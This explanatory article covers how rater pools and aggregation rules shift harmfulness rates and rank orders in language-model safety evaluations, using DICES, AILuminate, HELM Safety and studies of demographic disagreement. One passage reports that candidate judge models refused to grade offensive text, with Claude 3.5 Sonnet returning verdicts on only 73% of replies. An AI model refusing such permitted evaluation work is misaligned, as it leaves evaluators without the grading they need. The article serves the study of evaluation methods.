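# How the choice of raters and aggregation rule affects safety scores and rankings of language models

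## How do human ratings become a safety score and a ranking?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and some of that text can do harm, such as instructions for a weapon, encouragement to self-harm, or abuse of a minority. Safety evaluations estimate how often a model writes harmful text. An evaluator gives the model a fixed set of prompts, people or software judge whether each reply is harmful, and the evaluator combines the judgements into one score. Developers look at this score when deciding whether to release a model, and buyers look at it when choosing between products.

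A safety score is usually a harmfulness rate, the share of a model's outputs (or of the ratings of those outputs) that count as unsafe. Ordering models by their safety scores gives a safety ranking. The rate depends on the model's outputs, the rater pool and the aggregation rule. The rater pool is the group of people whose judgements are used in the score, described by their number, recruitment, training and demographics. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many ratings of one output into a single label or number. Changing the pool or the rule can change the rate even if the outputs stay the same. If the rate shifts more for one model than for another, the two may swap places in the ranking, which is called a rank reversal.

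### From prompts to a grade

AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard test for many models) from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a convenient example because its makers have documented most of the steps. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, privacy and suicide. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, while others imitate someone who knows a little about safety filters and invents an excuse, such as being a researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

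Software sends every prompt to the model and stores the replies. Each reply is then judged "violating" or "nonviolating" against a written standard, and the score is the share of replies judged violating. MLCommons divides that score by the score of a reference system, which it derives from the two best-scoring small open models. A model with a ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", one between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", and one at 3 or more "Poor". ("Excellent" requires an absolute rate of at most 0.1%.) If the reference system scores 2%, a model at 1.0% gets "Very Good" and a model at 1.1% gets "Good", a difference of twelve verdicts in 12,000 replies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarizes the safety of several frontier models under standard use by their grades of "Very Good" or "Good".

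When people judge the replies, the evaluator must recruit them and decide what to ask. MLCommons hired two companies to label a sample of replies, and three raters marked each reply as violating or nonviolating. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters of chatbot conversations answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a list of specific questions, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict unsafe. Other evaluators use a graded scale. According to Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, the original evaluation of XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, had four levels.

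With these formats, much of the aggregation can happen before anyone combines answers from different raters. To get a rate from a four-level scale, an evaluator has to choose the level at which "unsafe" begins. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count an "unsure" as safe, unsafe or half, or to drop it.

### The rating table and four ways to score it

A human evaluation produces one table per model, with a row for each output and a column for each rater. A cell holds 1 if the rater called the output unsafe and 0 if not. Many tables have gaps because few raters see every output. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, trace this view of ratings back to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979, and contrast it with the usual simplification, which keeps only one aggregated value per row. Large tables do exist, such as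 *PluriHarms*, which has 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts from 100 annotators, though they rated the harmfulness of prompts rather than model outputs.

An evaluator wants to estimate *h*, the fraction of a population that would call an output unsafe. The population might be all adults in a country, or all trained moderators at a firm. Rather than poll everyone, the evaluator asks *K* raters and uses the share who vote "unsafe" as the estimate. With few raters, this estimate is coarse. Three raters can only produce 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If *h* is 0.2, about a third of randomly drawn five-rater panels will contain nobody who calls the output unsafe, since 0.8⁵ is roughly 0.33.

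With the panel's share standing in for *h*, the four common rules are these:

- Majority vote: the output counts as unsafe if *h* > 1/2.
- Mean rule: the output scores *h* itself, and the harmfulness rate is the average of *h* over all outputs.
- Any-rater rule: the output counts as unsafe if at least one rater says so, that is, if the panel's share is above zero. For an output with population value *h*, a random panel of *K* raters will flag it with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*, so the result depends on the size of the panel.
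- Threshold rule: the output counts as unsafe if *h* ≥ *t*, for some *t* that the evaluator fixes in advance. Four votes out of five means *t* = 0.8.

Here is an invented model with four outputs and five raters, scored all four ways.

| Output | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Share unsafe | Majority vote | Mean rule | Any-rater rule | Four-of-five threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
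| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmfulness rate | | | | | | | 50% | 45% | 75% | 25% |

The same twenty ratings give an unsafe rate anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on the aggregation rule. The rate also depends on the raters. Rater 3 called three of the four outputs unsafe and rater 2 called only one unsafe, so a pool of people like rater 3 would have produced a much higher rate under most of these rules.

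A high agreement threshold can also leave items without a label. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges of serial drama, had five people choose between two versions of a story. At least four agreed on 114 of 135 pairs, and the other 21 went into a separate set for disagreement. A safety evaluator who sets such cases aside excludes the most contested outputs from the rate. Counting them as safe, as the table above does, keeps them in the denominator and gives a different rate.

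### Absolute ratings and comparisons in pairs

The ratings described so far are absolute, meaning that a rater judges each output on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two models' replies to the same prompt and picks the better or safer one. Many people find this easier than placing a single reply on a scale, but it produces a set of wins and losses rather than a rate of unsafe replies.

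The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn wins into a ranking. It gives each language model *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). Fitting finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable, and the language models are then ranked by strength. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%, their strengths are in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, and Bradley–Terry predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if no rater compared the two.

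Inferring results for unobserved pairs from observed ones requires enough data. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) decides each pair by majority vote and uses the mean for absolute scores. It uses Bradley–Terry only for an overall ranking, and only when the average item is linked to at least three others.

Pairwise results don't measure how safe a model is in absolute terms. If two models both explain how to build a bomb, one of them still wins the comparison. In most published work on rankings, voters also judged which answer was better in general rather than which was less harmful, so that work applies to safety rankings only by analogy.

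### How alike are two rankings?

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree. Scores from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), provide an example. The leaderboard averages five benchmarks, with higher scores for safer behaviour. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, collected the leaderboard's scores in November 2025. Four of the models scored as follows on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, and on AnthropicRedTeam, which replays attacks by people who tried to provoke harmful answers.

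| Model | HarmBench score | Rank | AnthropicRedTeam score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.96 | 4 |

Four models make six pairs. In both columns, GPT-5 ranks above Claude and Grok-4 ranks below the other three models, so four pairs are in the same order. The other two pairs, GPT-5 and Gemini, and Claude and Gemini, are in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Spearman's rho uses the differences in each model's rank, which here are 1, 1, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so with *n* = 4 models, the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (*n*(*n*²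 − 1)) gives 0.4.

The two columns use different prompts but the same raters and aggregation rule, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but not the effect of changing the rater pool. With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. Tau also ignores the size of the gap between scores. GPT-5 and Gemini differ by 0.33 on HarmBench and by 0.01 on AnthropicRedTeam, yet each gap counts as one pair, even though the smaller one could easily be noise.

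### Why three to five raters and a majority vote?

A panel of three or five raters is a sensible choice if every output really is either safe or unsafe and raters judge independently. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right in 89.6% of cases and a majority vote of five in 94.2%. Adding more raters improves accuracy by less and less, and an odd number prevents ties on a yes/no question.

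Raters may disagree without any of them being mistaken, which leaves majority vote with no error to correct. If 40% of a population sincerely finds a joke harmful and 60% does not, adding raters will bring the estimate closer to 40%, but majority vote will label the joke "safe". Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, call the assumption that each item has one correct answer the "single truth" paradigm. They point out that a comment that barely counts as "toxic" gets the same label as one that most raters would call toxic.

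Habit also influences how many labels each item gets. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace the convention of three to five labels per item to a 2008 paper by Snow and colleagues, and note that it comes from the general machine-learning literature rather than from work on evaluation. That many labels may not be enough to separate two models with similar rates, because the errors that remain after a majority vote can be as large as the difference between the rates.

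Budgets also limit how many raters can judge each item. For *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a collection of ratings of AI-generated images and videos, researchers spent about $150,000 and still considered 15 raters per item, the number the International Telecommunication Union suggests, impractical. Under a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item means rating fewer items, and *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings were more stable when each item got one rating than when half as many items got two. Homan and colleagues, however, argue that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many metrics. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), on synthetic speech, treats three raters as the practical minimum for a stable estimate of how much raters agree. None of these four sources establishes how many raters per item are needed for harm ratings.

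*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice to merge the three to five responses to each item into one before publishing the data. Anyone who has only the merged labels cannot apply a different aggregation rule. Standard evaluations also often lack identifiers that would link a rater's answers across items.

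### When software does the grading

People no longer judge each output in many current benchmarks. SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt harmful requests, originally relied on hand labels for the replies of 15 models. According to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, a classifier marks the replies on the HELM Safety leaderboard, which covered 81 models by version 1.17.0. Hand-labelling at that scale would be slow and hard to repeat in the same way for each new model.

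Automated grading still requires choosing the raters and a rule for combining their scores. When Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety, they averaged the scores given by two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on every benchmark that needed a judge. They had tested and rejected other candidates, partly because some refused to grade offensive text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, returned a usable verdict on only 73% of one model's HarmBench replies.

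MLCommons uses a larger ensemble for AILuminate and keeps its combination rule confidential. Ghosh and colleagues say they mainly wanted a low rate of harmful replies passed as safe, and also repeatable results. Like a low threshold, that priority makes the evaluator flag more replies, and they accept that it probably overcounts violations. They argue that the reference system has the same bias, so much of it cancels in the ratio. This is reasonable if false alarms are about equally frequent for every model, but if one model's style of answer sets off more of them, the ratio will not remove the difference.

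Automated graders are checked against human labels, so the choice of human raters and aggregation rule still matters when a model does the grading. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checks its judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human labels on 200 replies and finds 93% agreement. The judge labeled 100 replies unsafe and the humans labeled 112, so the 14 disagreements must be 13 harmful replies that the judge missed and one harmless reply that it flagged. Because the judge misses harmful replies more often than it flags harmless ones, it lowers the measured rate of harmful replies more for a model that produces many of them than for one that produces few, which narrows the gap between the two models.

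Human labels used to check automated safety judges also need a rule for resolving disagreements. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which tests such judges, two annotators worked independently and disagreed on 29 items. One designated annotator's answer became the final label on all 29. Designating the other annotator could have reversed those labels and changed the judges' measured accuracy.

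## How far does the harmfulness rate move when the raters change?

To find out how much a harmfulness rate depends on the raters, researchers show the same outputs to different people. DICES-350, a dataset published by Aroyo and colleagues, suits this well because every rater judged every output. It holds 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke one chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation against 16 safety questions.

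Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each of 12 groups defined by three age bands and four ethnic categories. They removed 19 people for poor work, such as rushing through the task or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 57 were women and 47 were men. There were 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters, and nearly half of all raters were in Generation Z. The pool is far more varied than the usual panel of three to five raters, but it isn't representative of the US population.

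### Experts and crowd on the same conversations

Each of the 350 conversations also has an expert label. One in-house safety specialist, from the staff who write the guidelines for raters, judged the conversation, and a pool of five experts then checked the verdict. The expert label and the crowd's majority vote disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Of all the conversations, 30% were unsafe only according to the expert label, and 4% only according to the crowd's vote.

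Based on these two figures, the experts' harmfulness rate is about 26 points higher than the crowd's. If both groups called the same *b* percent of the conversations unsafe, the experts' rate is *b* + 30 and the crowd's is *b* + 4, so the gap is the same for any *b*. With *b* at 20, for instance, the same chatbot would score 50% with the experts and 24% with the crowd.

The 26-point gap reflects a change in the aggregation rule as well as the change of raters. The expert label is one person's verdict that colleagues confirmed, while the crowd's label is the majority of 104 votes. The gap would be smaller in ordinary use, because Aroyo and colleagues chose the conversations so that about half already carried an unsafe label, which makes contested cases common. If everyone judged nine in ten conversations harmless and the remaining tenth resembled DICES-350, the gap would be 2.6 points.

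Because all the conversations come from one chatbot, they can't show a change in a ranking.

### Ethnicity, gender and severity

The crowd raters also disagreed with each other. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. It was called unsafe by 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters, so a majority vote would pass the reply in an all-White pool and flag it in an all-Black one. If three raters were drawn at random from one group, the chance that most of them would call the reply unsafe would be about 30% for White raters and 78% for Black raters.

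That conversation is a striking example, so it is weak evidence about the average. Homan and colleagues analysed 1,340 conversations, the 350 above and 990 others, with ratings from 252 people in the United States and India. They used a Bayesian multilevel model, which estimates each rater's general tendency to say "unsafe" and each conversation's general level of unsafety, and then estimates what demographics add. The rater term matters a great deal because a strict person who rates 350 conversations supplies 350 harsh ratings, and treating these as independent would attribute one person's habit to their whole group.

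Ethnicity on its own made no clear difference once the model held the other traits constant. The estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe was below 12.5% for each group of raters (White, East Asian, Black, South Asian, Indigenous and Latine). Gender on its own probably had some effect (89% probability), but the probability of a large effect was only 38%.

Differences were clearer when the researchers combined traits. South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either gender to answer "safe". East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to answer "unsafe". Averaging over all women, or over all Asian raters, cancels out opposite effects like these, so a pool of raters can look balanced on each trait separately and still lean one way because of the combinations in it.

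The size of the group differences also depended on the conversation. Experts had graded part of the data from "benign" to "extreme". Between those two grades, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% to 53% for Indigenous raters, but by only 11 percentage points for White raters. This suggests that it can be misleading to describe a group as simply strict or lenient, though only ten people in the study identified as Indigenous. Indigenous raters without a college education were estimated to be about three times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which is consistent with no difference. The paper gives contradictory results on age: older cohorts gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the results section, but younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones according to a figure caption and the discussion.

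The data cleaning may also have made the pool of raters look more uniform than it was. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters, and one reason for examining a rater was that they disagreed with the others unusually often. Each case was checked by hand before anyone was removed, but this kind of filter can still remove sincere dissenters along with careless workers.

### Does the pattern hold for images?

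*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment on about 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The 630 raters were balanced across 30 groups that combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, and each image received about 32 ratings. Raters rated how harmful the image was to them, and how harmful it would be to other people, from 0 to 4. The group averages were as follows.

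| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latine | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| Generation X | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Millennials | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Generation Z | 0.97 | 1.28 |

In a rank test that adjusts for age, ethnicity and type of content, the probability that a woman gives a higher score than a man was 0.55, compared with 0.5 if gender made no difference. This difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. The corresponding probability was 0.57 for Black against White raters and 0.503 for Generation Z against Generation X.

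The gaps between groups depended on the wording of the question. Women scored 0.23 above men when asked about harm to themselves, and 0.09 above men when asked about harm to others. The difference between Black and White raters was 0.43 on the first question and 0.20 on the second. *Just a strange pic* (2025) tested this pattern and found that the difference between answers to the two questions was significantly smaller for women than for men, and significantly larger for White annotators than for the rest. One explanation it offers is that women and non-White annotators are more sensitive to certain kinds of content. An evaluator who asks about harm to others will get more similar answers from different pools of raters than one who asks about harm to the raters themselves.

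The scores average near 1 on a five-point scale, but their distribution is skewed. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that "not harmful" was the most common response. A higher average for women could mean that they object to more images or object more strongly to the same ones. Only objecting to more images would raise a harmfulness rate that counts every non-zero score as unsafe.

Trained experts also rated these images, and unlike in DICES-350, the crowd was stricter than the experts. For a quarter of the images, most experts said "safe" and the crowd said "unsafe". Most of these disagreements were over images with stereotypes and social bias. However, the experts rated some violent images unsafe that the crowd considered harmless. Rastogi and colleagues see the result as a sign of possible gaps in the safety policy that the experts apply.

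Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each rater's two harm scores and then used the most common value across raters, which makes the crowd's verdict more likely to be "unsafe". They also favoured images on which the experts disagreed with one another or with the person who submitted the image. Neither choice explains why the gap would run in opposite directions for bias and violence. An evaluator therefore can't convert crowd scores into expert scores by adding a fixed number of points for the experts' greater strictness.

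### Agreement within groups and between them

Two groups of raters can have the same average rating and still differ in how much their members agree with each other. *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) presents GRASP, a framework that measures agreement within a group and agreement between its members and raters outside it.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement within a group. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If raters say "safe" twice as often as "unsafe", roughly the proportion in DICES-350, two people answering at random in that proportion would disagree 44% of the time. An alpha of 0.2 would then mean that real pairs disagree about 36% of the time, only modestly less than chance. Agreement across groups is calculated the same way, except that one member of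 each pair comes from outside the group.

The group association index is the within-group figure divided by the cross-group figure. A value of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they do with outsiders. A value above 1 suggests a shared perspective, and a value below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other.

Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether an index value could be due to chance. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times, leaving the ratings unchanged, and count how often the shuffled groups produce a value as extreme as the real one. They then correct for the number of groups tested, since some would look unusual by chance.

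Here are four of the groups in DICES-350.

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

Only the index for White men stayed significant after the correction. Grouping raters by age alone or gender alone produced no significant results even before the correction. Only nine raters were White men, so this is weak evidence about White men in general, but it is consistent with Homan and colleagues' claim that analyzing traits one at a time can hide patterns in their combinations.

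The index does not measure whether a group's standard is harsh or mild, because raters can agree closely on either. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the White men's agreement to mildness, since these raters chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". With "unsure" answers excluded, a pool of such raters would produce a harmfulness rate of about 25% under the mean rule, compared with about 33% for a pool with the two-to-one ratio of "safe" to "unsafe" answers, a difference due only to the raters.

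Rastogi and colleagues computed the same index for images and found that a different group stood out. Among the broad groups, only Black raters had a significant value after correction (1.12), and the values were higher for Black Generation Z raters (1.38) and Black Millennials (1.29). The broad group's index was high mainly because Black raters disagreed with everyone else, while the two younger subgroups' values were high because their members agreed with each other. A developer who uses a chatbot study to decide which groups to recruit may therefore choose the wrong ones for rating images.

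### The same score can mean different things

Raters can also differ in how they use a graded scale, since one person's 2 may be another person's 3. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two abilities that an ordinary correlation combines. A group of raters orders severity well if the share of truly unsafe items rises with each step up its scale. It discriminates well if it gives unsafe items higher scores than safe ones overall.

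A group of raters can discriminate tolerably well between safe and unsafe images even if some of its scores are interchangeable. Suppose that experts consider 10% of the images a hypothetical group scores 0 to be unsafe, 40% of those at each score from 1 to 3, and 90% of those it scores 4. The group separates the mildest and the worst images from the rest, but by the experts' standard, the differences between its scores of 1, 2 and 3 carry no information. An evaluator who counts images as unsafe from a score of 2 or 3 upward is therefore dividing that middle range arbitrarily.

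No one can observe true severity, so Mishra and colleagues used two stand-ins, the expert labels and the scores of all crowd raters outside the group being examined. On the image data, East Asian and Latine groups ordered images by severity least like the experts, although they told safe from unsafe about as well as other groups did. Compared with the rest of the crowd instead, the Black groups scored lowest both at ordering severity and at telling safe from unsafe. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the crowd's collective judgement may miss what historically marginalised people perceive and that the experts' guidelines may cover it better.

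Mishra and colleagues repeated the analysis on 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Groups for whom religion was important ordered the comments by severity less like everyone else did, while raters aged 18 to 24 matched the crowd most closely. A low value means only that a group's scale does not line up with the chosen standard, not that the group rates badly, and they ask others not to use the measure to exclude anyone.

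When raters use a scale differently, a common remedy is to subtract each rater's average score or rescale the rater's scores. This works if raters differ by a constant shift or stretch. It does not help when a group's middle scores follow a different order from the standard, because neither adjustment changes the order.

### How much do demographics explain?

Demographics explain only a small part of the variation in harm ratings. In *PluriHarms*, 10 of 13 traits significantly predicted how harmful people found a prompt. Raters with more exposure to toxic content online gave higher scores, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. But together the traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the model also allowed combinations of traits.

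These percentages are low partly because most of the variation in *PluriHarms* lies between prompts, and a rater's traits can't explain why one prompt is more harmful than another. A fairer measure is the share of the variation between raters that demographics explain.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, answer this for eight datasets, the only ones among 1,062 candidate records that gave both the demographics and the geographic background of their raters. They began with a model in which a rating is the sum of four parts:

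rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder

The variance of the strictness term measures how much people differ in how readily they generally call things unsafe. Saakyan and colleagues then added age, gender and (where known) ethnicity to the model, and recorded how far that variance fell. In a separate model, they instead added the rater's cultural zone, which groups countries by the values their inhabitants express in the World Values Survey.

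| Dataset | Material | Raters | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI images | 636 | 8.90% | 2.56% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | 379 | 4.43% (not significant) | 18.43% |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | about 1,300 | 2.73% | 1.42% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.41% | 7.61% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.52% (not significant) | 1.72% (not significant) |
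| D3 | Offensive text | about 4,300 | 0.80% | 5.22% |
| CREHate | Toxic text | about 1,000 | 5.58% | 0.40% (not significant) |
| Severity | Harmful topics | about 1,400 | 1.59% | 3.26% |
| Average | | | 5.25% | 5.08% |

Only PRISM and DICES-990 concern chatbot text, so the averages cover ratings of harmful content in general. The cultural average also depends heavily on CulturalFrames, a dataset about cultural stereotypes, and falls to 3.2% without it.

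Culture explains some differences between raters that demographics do not. When Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zone to a model that already included demographics, rater variance fell by a further 4.64% on average, and the improvement was significant in six of the eight datasets. In DIVE, culture explained nothing beyond demographics. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the zones are crude, since they assign everyone from a country the same values.

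The table also shows that statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect. In D3, demographics explain only 0.8% of the differences between raters, but the effect is clearly significant because the dataset has over 150,000 ratings. In NLPositionality, they explain 10.5%, but the effect is not significant, which can happen when a sample is small or unbalanced.

If demographics explain 5% of the differences between raters, the other 95% remain among people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a rater's moral values or rating habits predicted safety labels better than demographics did. The make-up of a pool can still matter, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

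Suppose that the share of outputs a rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 15 points across raters, and that the pool consists of two equally large groups. If group membership explains 5.25% of the variance, the average member of one group flags about 7 points more than the average member of the other. A pool drawn entirely from the stricter group would therefore give a rate about 7 points higher than a pool drawn entirely from the other group. Raising the stricter group's share of the pool from 50% to 70% would raise the rate by only about 1.4 points.

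The difference between rater groups is easier to detect in a larger pool. With five raters who judge every output, the rate varies by about 6.5 points (one standard deviation) depending on which individuals are selected, as much as the whole difference between the groups. With 100 raters, it varies by about 1.5 points. Individual differences average out as the pool grows, but the group difference remains as long as the pool's composition stays the same. Most evaluations use small panels, so their rates can depend as much on which individuals take part as on which groups they come from.

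### Stricter raters, or different objections?

General strictness and disagreement about particular content can produce the same gap in a harmfulness rate. They have different consequences for a ranking. If a new pool is simply 10 points stricter about every model, a model at 20% goes to 30%, one at 25% goes to 35%, and the order survives. If the new raters object more to stereotypes and less to gore, a model that tends to produce stereotypes loses ground to one that tends to produce gore. (With a cut-off in the aggregation rule, general strictness can also move models by unequal amounts, when one of them has more outputs near the cut-off.)

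The 5% figure covers only strictness. Saakyan and colleagues used a model that gives each rater one strictness value for all items, so any disagreement over particular items is counted in the remainder. A group could be as strict as the others on average but object to quite different things, and it would contribute nothing to the 5%. The small percentage is therefore reassuring about the average rate, but much less so about rankings.

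*Who and What?* (2026), a study of datasets of harmful language, treats annotation as an interaction between annotators and items because earlier work had found hints that people differ in how sensitive they are to particular words. Finding such interactions requires many ratings of the same item by members of different groups, and few safety datasets have these.

Saakyan and colleagues looked at single items in another part of their study. They grouped countries into four cultural quadrants by whether their values lean traditional or secular, and towards survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that a majority in one quadrant would call it unsafe while majorities in the other three would call it safe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this definition. One comment in D3 attacked the Roman Catholic Church. All five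 raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant called it harmful, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did.

The 10% is a rough estimate. A quadrant needed only three ratings of an item to be included, so some of the splits will be due to chance. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability above 0.7 instead of 0.5, the share dropped to about 3%.

The direction of the splits helps distinguish a difference in strictness from disagreement about content. If one group were merely stricter, hardly any item would be unsafe to the milder group alone. DICES-990, the companion to DICES-350, had raters in India and the United States, who fall into different quadrants. Of its 990 conversations, 107 were unsafe only to the quadrant that includes India, and 23 only to the one that includes the United States. This imbalance suggests a difference in strictness.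 Counting just these clear cases, replacing the American raters with the Indian ones would raise the majority-vote rate by about 8.5 points. The 23 conversations that go the other way are either noise or real disagreement about content.

In DICES-350, disagreements between experts and crowd were similarly one-sided, with about 105 conversations in one direction and 14 in the other, so a difference in strictness probably accounts for most of that 26-point gap. In CREHate, a collection of potentially toxic posts, by contrast, each of the three quadrants was alone in considering a substantial number of posts unsafe (33, 92 and 49). Differences in strictness alone would not easily produce this pattern.

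The clearest disagreement over content is in the image ratings, where the crowd was harsher than the experts on bias and milder on some of the violence. Replacing experts with members of the public should therefore raise the harmfulness rate of an image generator prone to stereotypes and could lower the rate of one prone to gore. This could reverse the ranking of two such generators, but that is a prediction, because Rastogi and colleagues compared groups of raters rather than image generators.

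## How far does the harmfulness rate move when the aggregation rule changes?

An evaluator can isolate the effect of the aggregation rule by scoring the same ratings with different rules. The first choice is how to combine one person's answers to several questions into a single verdict.

### Sixteen questions, one verdict

Raters in DICES-350 answered 16 safety questions about each chatbot reply: eight about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about political affiliation, and two about policy matters such as promoting a brand or a celebrity. Aroyo and colleagues coded a rater's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe if every answer was "no".

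This applies the any-rater rule to questions instead of raters, so a single violation marks the whole reply as harmful. That makes sense if one violation is enough to break a safety policy, since a reply that incites hatred is unsafe even if it contains no misinformation. But the rule ignores severity, so promoting a brand counts as much as encouraging violence.

The length of the checklist also affects the rate. Suppose a rater mistakenly says "yes" to 2% of questions, at random. The chance of at least one mistaken "yes" is 28% over 16 questions (1 − 0.98¹⁶) and 38% over the 24 questions of DICES-990. Real mistakes probably cluster in a few careless raters, which would lower both figures, but a longer checklist still gives each rater more chances to call a reply unsafe.

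The rate also depends on whether the evaluator combines answers across questions before or after taking a majority vote. Suppose five raters judge a reply. One says "yes" only to bias, another only to misinformation and a third only to brand promotion, while the other two say "no" throughout. If the evaluator first combines each rater's answers, as in DICES, three of the five raters consider the reply unsafe, so a majority vote flags it. If the evaluator first takes a majority vote on each question, every question has at least four "no" answers, so the reply passes.

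*ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI systems, uses the question-by-question order. Annotators pick the harms they see in a short scenario, and the framework keeps each harm that at least half of them picked. If no harm reaches half, it keeps those picked most often. In the example above, it would record all three harms, though only one rater noticed each.

### What should happen to "unsure"?

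The 104 raters in DICES-350 gave 36,400 verdicts, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The harmfulness rate across all verdicts depends on how the evaluator treats the unsure ones.

| Treatment of "unsure" | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Count as safe | 33% |
| Drop | about 35% |
| Count as half | about 36% |
| Count as unsafe | about 39% |

Dropping the unsure verdicts amounts to assuming that the unsure raters would have split between safe and unsafe in the same proportion as the other raters. The gap between the lowest and highest rates equals the share of unsure verdicts, so it is wider for a model whose replies are harder to judge.

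Whether unsure raters are counted can also change the label of a single output. Suppose that 50 of 104 raters call a reply unsafe, 46 call it safe and 8 are unsure. Those 50 are 48% of all raters but 52% of those who gave a definite answer, so a majority vote flags the reply only if the unsure raters are excluded.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for chatbots acting as counsellors, excluded neutral verdicts when checking its automated judge against two experts. The experts judged 100 dialogues, and the exclusions left 90 or 91 for each expert and 86 for their consensus. The 14 dialogues missing from the consensus are probably among the hardest, so the automated judge's agreement with the experts on the other 86 is likely to overstate how well it would do on all 100.

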